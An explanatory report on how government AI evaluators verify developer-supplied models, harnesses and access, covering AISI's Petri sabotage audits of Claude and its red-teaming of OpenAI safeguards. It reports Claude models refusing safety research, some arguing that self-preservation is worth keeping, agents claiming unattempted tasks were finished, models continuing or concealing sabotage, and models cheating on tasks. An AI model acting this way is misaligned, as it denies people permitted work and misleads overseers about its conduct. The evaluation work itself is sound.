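# How government AI evaluators verify developer-supplied evaluation tools and access to models

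## What developers supply to evaluators and what has to be checked

Government AI evaluators are public bodies that test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They also test safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and refusal training that stop a released model from helping with harmful requests. Much of this testing is pre-deployment, meaning it happens before the developer (the company that built the model) releases it. Nobody outside the company has a copy of the model at that stage, so the evaluator has to work with what the developer supplies and decide how much of it to accept without checking.

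### The evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. Several large developers let it test models before release.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published tests. NIST now uses a third name for it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers among the center's tasks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI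 have signed such agreements, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and oversees general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, so it has legal authority over developers that the other two lack.

Two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, often come up alongside these. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from them and has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of aims its makers did not intend. According to *About Apollo*, it is now a public benefit corporation and also builds a tool for monitoring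 AI agents. This matters because an evaluator's sources of income can affect its findings.

### One test from start to finish

When an evaluator tests whether an unreleased model can break into a computer system on its own, the developer can supply the model version, the endpoint, the harness, the test questions, the safeguard settings, the logs, and its own results for comparison. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, gives a fair idea of how such a test runs.

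AISI has only a short time with the model, so before it gets access it writes down its tasks, scoring rules and baselines, and drafts the report. A common task is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. A program can score this task by checking whether the model found the flag. The evaluator may write the tasks itself or take some from the developer. If the developer supplies tasks, it may already have trained the model on them, perhaps unintentionally.

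The developer then opens access, usually through an endpoint, which is an online interface to a model that stays on the developer's machines. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, so the evaluator can run its own copy. The endpoint runs a version of the model from some point in its development. For one of its 2025 tests, AISI had access to a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. AISI has also considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one, but it acknowledges that nobody has settled how close the resemblance must be.

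Evaluators usually need more than one version of a model. If the model refuses to attack the target, the evaluator learns something about its refusals but very little about its ability. So AISI also asks for a helpful-only version, which has refusals reduced or removed, and for the means to switch the other safeguards on and off.

A model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. AISI built and published its own framework for this, Inspect, but the developer may have a harness that suits its model better. The choice of harness affects elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's strongest performance. So does the agent's computing budget. AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on that budget changes the capability a test measures. AISI therefore wants regular conversations with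 the company staff who know the model best.

The evaluator keeps transcripts of the test, but the developer decides whether these include the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The developer's servers may also record the evaluator's questions, and training a model on those questions would make the next test worthless. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) treats this as half of a shared problem, since each side has secrets to keep from the other. AISI asks for non-logging guarantees, which the evaluator also takes on trust.

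At the end, the evaluator compares its scores with the developer's internal results. A large gap suggests that one side elicited the model's capabilities poorly or made a mistake. Finding the cause takes time, and evaluators seldom have much. AISI's plan allowed a few days for its lightest automated tests and several weeks for the deepest. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

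### Four questions about any result

Evaluators need to check that the model they are testing is the one the developer will release or use. That includes the version, the endpoint and the safeguard settings, but evaluators see only what the interface returns. An old snapshot may reflect the release schedule rather than an attempt to mislead. Long tests make the problem worse because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a model can change so much in 20 working days that the results no longer describe the product. Even tests of the right model can be misleading if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test. Apollo Research warned in May 2026 that a model capable of deception could use this ability to look harmless under test and act differently afterwards.

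The harness and the test questions may also fail to measure what they are said to measure. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, gives the example of a capture-the-flag exercise that may test puzzle-solving more than real offensive skill. Scores can also be too high because the model cheats. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A weak harness makes scores too low, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which has happened.

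A score also depends partly on chance, so it may change when someone else runs the test. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. Small changes in wording or in temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) can also shift scores. A second team can repeat the test only if it knows the exact model version, settings, prompts and scoring method, so ISED wants evaluators to record these, along with any conflict of interest.

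The last question, whether anything is missing from the record, is the hardest to answer from outside. A developer could run a test ten times and submit only the best run. It could also report only the scores it got with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look safer than it will be once somebody finds a way around them. Companies sometimes offer a statement in place of documents. OpenAI, for instance, attested to METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. Such a statement has some value because it puts the company's word on the record, but it gives the evaluator no way to find a result the company left out.

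### Access to the model, the documents and the staff

Specialists divide access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only versions and the chain of thought here, since in both cases the evaluator is still reading text. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as log-probabilities, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on the evaluator's own data). White-box access covers everything: the weights, the activations (the model's internal activity) and the gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output.

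Log-probabilities are one example of how deeper access helps an evaluator. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. An evaluator that can see the logarithms of these probabilities can add them up for all the tokens in an answer to calculate the chance of the model producing exactly that answer. Without them, it has to ask the same question many times and count how often the answer appears. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries on average, an evaluator that tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905).

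White-box methods can bring out harmful behaviour that questioning a model cannot. Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for them, because inspecting a model's internal activity depends less on its outward good behaviour. But deeper access carries security risks. Log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture, and someone with white-box access might reconstruct parts of the model or steal it. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface. As of January 2026, they wrote, no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and how deep access should go remains in dispute.

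Access to documents and staff can matter as much as access to the model. Useful documents cover the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's internal tests and the design of its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would add governance records, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with employees. Apollo Research went further in September 2026, calling for embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. It argued that recent incidents arose early in development, where a test of the finished model could not have caught them. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary".

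### The AL1 to AL3 proposal

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues found that term too vague to use, and in January 2026 they proposed three access levels, each including everything in the one before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When the authors think it suitable |
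|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought and switchable filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, description of safeguards, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models that pose low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, log-probabilities, control of sampling, filter responses | Tool configurations and settings, detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Releases with significant jumps in capability |
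| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, full access to filters | Full internal reports and transcripts, make-up of the training data, harness design, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step-changes in capability, release decisions that depend on the results, or cases where privacy-preserving tools make white-box access safe |

The paper's assessment that AL2 is within developers' reach today is based on public information, so it may be wrong about what some companies already provide in private.

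The step from AL2 to AL3 matters most for verifying a developer's account. At AL1 the evaluator gets assertions about the developer's internal tests, and at AL2 it gets a description of the methods. It gets the full reports and transcripts only at AL3, which is the first level that gives it a real chance of noticing that something is missing. None of the three lists includes a way to confirm that the model behind the endpoint is the one customers will receive, so even an evaluator with AL3 access could be testing the wrong model.

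Brundage and colleagues published a different scale in the same month. Its four AI Assurance Levels rank audits by how much the auditor relies on the company's statements. They place the best current practice at the first level. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels unfeasible for now.

### Four ways to check a developer's claim

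Replication means independently running a test again. If a developer reports that its model falls just short of a danger threshold for autonomous AI research, an outside team can repeat the tests behind that result with the same prompts and scoring. This can expose mistakes in the original run, but if the test is badly designed, repeating it will produce the same misleading result.

Reanalysis means recomputing a result from the original data, as when a drug regulator's statisticians use a trial's patient records to calculate the drug's effect themselves. It costs less than a new test and catches errors in counting, scoring and statistics, but it can do little to detect or correct for data the company didn't hand over.

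Reviewers of a written argument check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, as METR did in March 2026 with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. They can find gaps in the reasoning and identify tests that don't measure the right thing. But they work from documents, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that documents describe how a system's designers intended it to operate, which may differ from how it does operate.

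Inspection means checking records at their source, as when an official visits a hospital to compare the figures in a company's submission with the patients' files. It is the most direct way to find out whether a record is complete, but it is rare in AI. One METR staff member came close in early 2026, spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and finding several new vulnerabilities. The Forum's guide to third-party assessment covers replication and review at length but omits reanalysis and inspection, the two methods that depend most on a developer opening its raw records.

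## The UK institute's tests of Claude with a tool made by Anthropic

In 2025 and 2026, AISI tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would sabotage AI safety research, using a tool that Anthropic had written. A sabotage test has to establish what a model will do when it has an opportunity to misbehave. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, AISI describes this as a much harder scientific problem than measuring what a model can do, as a capture-the-flag exercise does. Evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, can also make the results misleading.

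### How Petri works

Anthropic released the tool, Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), in October 2025. In each Petri test, or audit, one language model (the auditor) runs the test, a second (the target) undergoes it, and a third (the grader) scores it.

A researcher starts by writing a seed instruction, a short plain-English description of the situation to test. In one of Anthropic's examples, the target works for a fictional company, gets a routine request to summarise some documents, and comes across evidence of wrongdoing in them. The auditor turns the seed into a full scene by writing the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins), inventing tools for the target and playing the user. If the target calls a tool to open a file, the auditor makes up the file's contents and returns them as the tool's response.

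The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, which it often does when the target refuses or remarks that this looks like a test. One audit can therefore have several branches. AISI's first study with the tool, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* by Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), gives separate figures for the last branch, for any branch and for the average over branches. If the target mentions a test in the first of two branches but not in the second, it counts as unaware on the last branch, aware on any branch, and half aware on average.

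At the end, the grader reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour on dimensions such as deception and awareness of the test. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that now develops the tool, says in its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, that the current version has 38 dimensions and more than 170 ready-made seeds.

Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds and found its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be the lowest-risk model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic said the comparison was less certain because Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about being tested. An outside evaluator should be able to check such a result, though ranking the developer's own model first doesn't necessarily mean the tool is biased.

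### The sabotage scenarios

AISI simulated a leading AI company in which the model being tested works as a research assistant. The assistant's task is always to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model. AISI worries that a model could do this work badly on purpose, for instance by weakening safety guardrails, putting a subtle bug into a monitoring system or poisoning the training data of a future model.

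The scenarios vary in the aim of the research, the work involved, the model under study and the amount of human contact. Some aims are ordinary, such as better maths or fewer faulty tool calls, while others concern safety, such as reducing a model's self-preservation or its tendency to report wrongdoing to the authorities without good grounds. The target model might write training data, summarise experiments or choose a monitor for live traffic. In some scenarios the target learns that the model it is changing is itself, which AISI calls a replacement threat. In some it works alone and calls a tool to signal that it has finished.

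The first study tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. AISI wanted topics likely to provoke unusual behaviour, so it chose the safety aims after seeing how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of the Opus 4.5 snapshot behaved. This is a sensible way to test whether Claude will misbehave, but it makes the scenarios fit Claude better than GPT-5. Differences between the two companies' models may therefore come partly from the choice of topics.

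### A harness copied from Claude Code's traffic

AISI found that the open-source version of Petri often produced unrealistic conversations. Without enough guidance, the auditor model invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results, or failed to act like a real user. The target model could reasonably take any of these as a sign that it was being tested.

AISI therefore built its own harness on top of Petri, modelled on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AISI used a proxy to read the requests Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and work out which tools Claude Code has, when it calls the model and how it manages long conversations. AISI then wrote a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools, so the auditor no longer had to invent them.

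This made AISI less dependent on Anthropic, because it could learn what a realistic harness looks like from a product its own staff were using. (Government evaluators got Codex, the equivalent harness for OpenAI's models, from OpenAI itself.) But AISI's scenarios take place inside Anthropic, where the target is a hypothetical internal version of Claude Code. The traffic comes from a customer's use of the product, so it can't show how Anthropic has set it up for its own researchers.

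### Checking whether the test looked real

A model can suspect that it is being tested because of its surroundings, such as a fake-looking tool result, or because of the task itself. AISI calls these environment-driven and task-driven awareness. To separate them, it took records of its staff's real work with Claude Code, had a language model summarise each session as a task, and ran those tasks again in the new harness. Because the tasks matched, any remaining difference between the real sessions and the reruns had to come from the surroundings.

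AISI then showed models a real transcript and a simulated one and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. The best model, the Opus 4.5 snapshot, was right 62% of the time. Most of the others scored below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. In a second comparison, on the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from the new harness less test-like than those from the original Petri 74% of the time.

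The harness's good results did not carry over to the more important test, in which AISI paired sabotage scenarios with real usage. Every model it tried could tell the two apart, often because the simulated tasks were so sensitive and high-stakes. AISI argues that when the tasks themselves make a model suspect a test, this undermines the results less than it seems to, because the model would be just as suspicious if given the same tasks in real work. This argument holds only if real tasks resemble the simulated ones, and AISI acknowledges that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks it simulates.

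The 62% figure also has weaknesses. AISI left GPT-5 out of these comparisons. All the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each judging model had produced its own simulated ones, so a model could have been reacting to differences in writing style. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which Souly and Kirk co-authored, later measured this effect and found that the identity of the model behind a real-use transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. Every judge found Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. If that was also true of the snapshot, its simulated transcripts would have looked more genuine than they should have, and a fairer comparison might have given a figure above 62%.

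The wording of the question also affects the results. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could do much worse on another. AISI rotated eight prompts in its paired comparisons, which reduces this problem, but low accuracy can still result from a badly worded question. Reassuringly, Li and colleagues also found that models showed little bias towards transcripts from their own company's models.

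Newer models seem better at telling simulated sessions from real ones. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, re-created 50 real Claude Code sessions from the user's opening message and asked models to compare each copy with the original. They tried two techniques for making audits more realistic. One has the target model criticise and choose among the auditor's possible next steps, and the other, called Dish, runs the target inside a real production harness. Even with whichever technique worked better, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the copy as more realistic less than 20% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The set-up differed from AISI's, so this isn't a direct retest of the earlier harness, but it suggests that an evaluator has to validate its harness again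 for each generation of models.

More realism can also weaken a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), which adopted AISI's distinction between tasks and surroundings, reported that its more realistic scenarios hid opportunities for misbehaviour so well that some models missed them.

### No sabotage found, and many refusals

Souly and colleagues found no research sabotage by any of the four models. The automated grader flagged a small share of audits. Human reviewers read some of these and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms. In most, the model had done something suboptimal but had given reasonable grounds for it. AISI's best guess was that the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario.

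Reading the flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not sabotage that the grader missed. AISI acknowledges that it had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so nobody knows how often the grader would catch a real one. Testing it on transcripts with planted sabotage would have given some idea.

More surprisingly, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 snapshot often declined to help with the safety research. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 very rarely. Sometimes the models objected to the research itself, writing for example that a model's self-preservation can be valid and worth keeping. They also objected to taking part in their own training, or to making changes with broad effects without human approval. The threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate. When models worked alone, they often reported the task as finished without attempting it, and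 some began to comply after two or three automatic reminders.

AISI's researchers encountered the same behaviour in their own work when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the scenario descriptions for this study, on the grounds that the research involved deception or harmful capabilities. A model that refuses a task can't sabotage it, so the main finding of no sabotage rests on fewer real opportunities than the number of scenarios suggests.

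Sonnet 4.5 also mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, and the Opus 4.5 snapshot did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. These mentions don't necessarily mean that the models believed they were being tested, since they often went on to treat the scenario as real. A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so counts of such remarks probably understate awareness. Asking a model directly gives something closer to an upper limit. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe measuring evaluation awareness as an unsolved problem.

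Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't rule out sabotage that happens only when a model is highly confident of escaping detection, or only after a trigger that AISI didn't try. The scenarios cover a narrow range of research tasks, and the study doesn't look at other routes to harm, such as sabotage of ordinary code or of a company's decisions.

### The April 2026 follow-up

In April 2026, AISI summarised a second round of tests in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, and Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave the details in a paper of the same title. This time all four models tested were Anthropic's: pre-release snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The suite had grown to 297 scenarios, and in each one the model worked through a whole task alone. AISI also ran the models inside Claude Code itself instead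 of the imitation it had used before.

AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage, and human reviewers again attributed the few flagged cases to grader errors. Refusals had fallen to nearly zero for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but Kirk and colleagues note that all the models sometimes completed only part of a task.

AISI added a continuation test. It had a separate model write realistic work histories in which an AI agent had begun to undermine safety research. AISI cut these histories off at various points and gave them to the Claude model being tested as its own earlier work. The model could expose and correct the problem or continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

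AISI also compared the models' reasoning with what they told the user. In some of the continued cases, the history already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65% of those, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. The 65% is a share of a small group of cases, so it doesn't measure how often Mythos Preview would hide sabotage in ordinary use.

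UK AISI regards the continuation test as less direct evidence than the main one, because a model may never encounter such a history in real work. It could encounter one when several models share a project and one takes over another's unfinished task. It is unclear whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it. The test could also be flawed if a model detects that the history wasn't its own work and reacts to that. Kirk and colleagues checked for this "prefill awareness" and found little of it.

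Evaluation awareness is the bigger problem. All four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real usage when AISI asked them to. Opus 4.7, the only model that never continued the sabotage, also showed notably higher awareness unprompted. The results can't show whether its 0% rate reflects better behaviour or partly reflects suspicion that it was being tested.

Starting from real work would make a continuation test more convincing. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), Lim and Neo cut off real coding sessions from a public collection and had an auditor model continue them. When a grader compared the results with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and audits that Petri had built from scratch 29%. An evaluator can do this without any private records from the developer.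 However, Lim and Neo were looking for agents that overstep their instructions, and a public collection of ordinary work contains no history of real sabotage to continue.

### What AISI still relied on Anthropic for

In the first study, Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor in every audit, including audits of itself. AISI chose it because it did best in early comparisons, and there's no sign that it was lenient with other Claude models. But the auditor strongly influences what happens in an audit. AISI prompted it to look for misalignment, which sometimes led it to distort harmless tasks. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's maths into one about solving pupils' homework for them, which models sometimes refused. When AISI removed this pressure from the prompt, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 and rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 snapshot.

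*Audit tools of the trade* (2026), an outside study by Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, found even larger effects from small choices. The researchers varied the background material they gave the auditor and measured reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. When the auditor had an existing codebase to draw on, the average score for one pairing of auditor and target fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on Petri's ten-point scale. When the auditor had transcripts of the target's past behaviour, the average for another pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1, and a summary of the related benchmark alone produced most of that increase. The study found no consistent effect on the other two behaviours it covered, which did not include sabotage. Still, an evaluator that runs one auditor with one set of instructions can't know how much its result depends on those choices.

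The obvious check is to repeat some of the audits with another company's model as the auditor. Petri allows this, and Anthropic did it for *Petri 2.0*, with Claude and GPT models as auditors and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as graders. It would have added little work to AISI's study and removed the design's most awkward feature, the use of an Anthropic model to audit Anthropic's own models.

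AISI's access to reasoning was also uneven. Anthropic gave AISI the full chain of thought for its models, but AISI had no such access for GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in AISI's results, but this doesn't show that it was the least suspicious of being tested, because AISI couldn't read its reasoning and GPT-5 writes less than the Claude models when it calls tools. Anthropic's cooperation exposed its models to closer scrutiny. AISI could find the gap between Mythos Preview's reasoning and the model's reports only because it could see the reasoning.

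AISI also had to assume that the snapshots resembled the models Anthropic later released, and it has only limited evidence for this. The Opus 4.5 snapshot was unavailable for one of the realism comparisons, so AISI used the released model. It reports that the two gave very similar results on other measures of prompted awareness, but it reports no such comparison for sabotage or refusals.

### What open code does and doesn't settle

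Petri's code is public, so AISI could see how the tool worked, find its faults and rebuild the parts it didn't trust. Other researchers could test it too, as Slater and colleagues did. This largely addresses the worry that a developer might hide something in its testing software that works in its favour, at least for the code.

Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, IT Brief New Zealand reported in May 2026. Anthropic said it wanted to keep the tool independent of any AI company so that people would see its results as neutral. Petri already ran on AISI's Inspect framework, as The Decoder reported when the tool was released. Meridian Labs now describes Petri as a collaboration with AISI's Red Team, with which it also built Dish.

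The groups remain close, however. Kai Fronsdal, Petri's first author, also co-wrote AISI's April study and is affiliated with both AISI and Meridian Labs. Anthropic provided most of the computing power for the study by Ahlqvist and colleagues, and one of the study's senior authors works at the company. The researchers disclose these ties, which don't make their findings wrong, and Ahlqvist and colleagues are frank about how artificial Petri's audits still look. But the same people increasingly build and check the tool, which makes outside work such as that of Slater and colleagues more valuable.

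The Claude and GPT models used as target, auditor or grader are closed. Anyone can download Petri and run the same seeds, but by then a developer may have updated or withdrawn a model, and a pre-release snapshot may never have been public. Having Petri's code also doesn't give anyone a right to use the models. Meridian Labs warns users that companies may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, which this kind of audit can involve. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

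## Government tests of OpenAI models with versions and software supplied by OpenAI

AISI could inspect and rebuild Petri because Anthropic had published the code. A commercial model's safeguards are harder to examine because they run on the developer's servers, and an outsider who sends a harmful request sees only whether an answer comes back. A tester needs the company's help to find out which safeguard stopped the request, or what would happen if that safeguard failed. OpenAI gave the British and American institutes some of this help in 2025.

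### What OpenAI supplied in 2025

AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf, in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI received prototypes of safeguards, helpful-only models, internal policy guidance on biological misuse and the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off selected protections during testing. AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had in-depth access, but the list of what it received comes from OpenAI.

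OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs separate models that monitor the conversation and can block an answer, and has an enforcement system that can ban the account.

Switching off one protection at a time let AISI test the others separately. A tester can use a helpful-only model to measure underlying ability, and also to produce harmful answers and see whether the monitors detect them. OpenAI also disabled account bans, because they would have locked the testers out.

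The monitors' chain of thought helped AISI find weaknesses faster because it shows why a monitor let an answer through. Without it, a tester would have to work that out by trying many variations of the same request.

In its policy guidance, OpenAI told AISI what the company counted as biological misuse. Without it, the two sides could have argued about whether a given answer was a failure. But the guidance also limited the test to whether the safeguards enforced OpenAI's rules, so an answer on a dangerous topic missing from those rules would not have counted as a failure.

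Because AISI had prototypes, OpenAI could correct faults before release. AISI attacked a version, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special test configurations in response to AISI's findings. AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led to changes in the product, the enforcement of bans and the training of the monitors. This arrangement is good for verifying repairs because the people who found a fault can test the corrected version.

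According to OpenAI, AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI also expected that anyone developing a new attack would trigger so many warnings that they would eventually be banned. The test did produce warnings, but it couldn't confirm that bans would follow because OpenAI had turned them off. The results also don't show how easily a criminal would find the same weaknesses, because AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and criminals can't.

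In 2025, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system was built, and it later tested the released product. CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it fixed within one business day. Testing the released product ensures that the evaluator has the right version, but customers are already using it by then.

### The GPT-5.5 fix that AISI could not confirm

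In April 2026 both institutes tested GPT-5.5 before its launch. Each received a version with reduced refusals and a snapshot of the model that OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), calls a "representative launch checkpoint". The institutes had to rely on OpenAI's claim that this checkpoint was representative. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints that differed slightly from the released model, so it planned to repeat its tests after launch.

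AISI also tested the safeguards against use of the model in cyberattacks, using malicious queries that OpenAI supplied. After six hours of expert work, AISI found a weakness that let the model give prohibited answers to all of the queries, including in tasks where the model worked as an agent over several turns.

OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. However, the version it provided to AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI disclosed this in the system card.

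Using OpenAI's queries did little to weaken the first half of this test, because the company would have little basis for calling its own queries unfair when its safeguards failed on them. A pass after the repair would have been weaker evidence. OpenAI knew the queries and had seen the attack, so it could have blocked that combination and left similar ones open.

A proper retest would start by repeating the same attack on the final configuration. AISI would then vary the attack and add harmful queries that OpenAI had never seen. The retest would also need harmless security questions, because safeguards that block everything would pass the rest of the test while making the product useless to people who defend computer networks.

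All of this depends on having the right configuration. AISI's problem was noticeable, but if the settings had differed more subtly from those at launch, AISI might have completed its retest and reported confidently on a system that no customer would use. AISI could reduce that risk by comparing a signed record of the settings with those of the released system, although the record would still come from OpenAI.

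In the system card, OpenAI also reports that external testers attacked the cyber safeguards in separate campaigns, and that the launch configuration blocked every high-severity failure they had found and verified. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone repeated AISI's attack. The card describes the position at launch, and AISI could have looked at this again later, when the final safeguards were running in a public product.

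### OpenAI's advice to evaluators

A month later, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), whose main recommendation is that outside testers choose a harness to suit the claim they want to make. To find out the most a model can do, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably put together. To compare two models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should give themselves the tools and budget of the attacker they have in mind.

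OpenAI also wants reports to state the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost. It wants them to explain how the evaluator checked for cheating, refusals, faulty tasks, questions the model had seen in training, and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging).

OpenAI asks anyone testing the capabilities of its models to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. It argues that people will use the model through software like this, so a test in a minimal harness can miss abilities that will be available to customers. For example, GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long task so that the model can keep track of it. An evaluator whose harness lacked compaction would have underestimated the model, which is a worse mistake than overestimating it if the purpose is to find dangerous abilities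 before release.

### How much the budget and the scoring change

AISI's results support OpenAI's position on token budgets. OpenAI cites AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. When AISI raised the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit.

AISI found the same pattern on shorter cyber tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Newer models gained more than older ones, so tests with a low limit also understate the progress between generations.

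The effect is even larger when AISI expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that the leading models' horizon on cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate, was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Extra tokens didn't help on HealthBench, a medical test, where every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

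A single score from a test with a low token limit is weak evidence of the most a model can do. AISI now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more tokens no longer let a model complete harder tasks. GPT-5.5's results were still improving at AISI's limits of 50 million tokens for short tasks and 100 million for cyber ranges (simulated networks). It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, which probably underestimates what it could do with a higher limit.

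Scoring can affect results as much as the budget does. METR also measures time horizons, usually at a 50% success rate and mostly on software tasks. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating. When those successes were not counted, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure. In June 2026 METR (2026) reported that the model had cheated more often than any other public model tested in METR's ReAct harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR arrived at three estimates:

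| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

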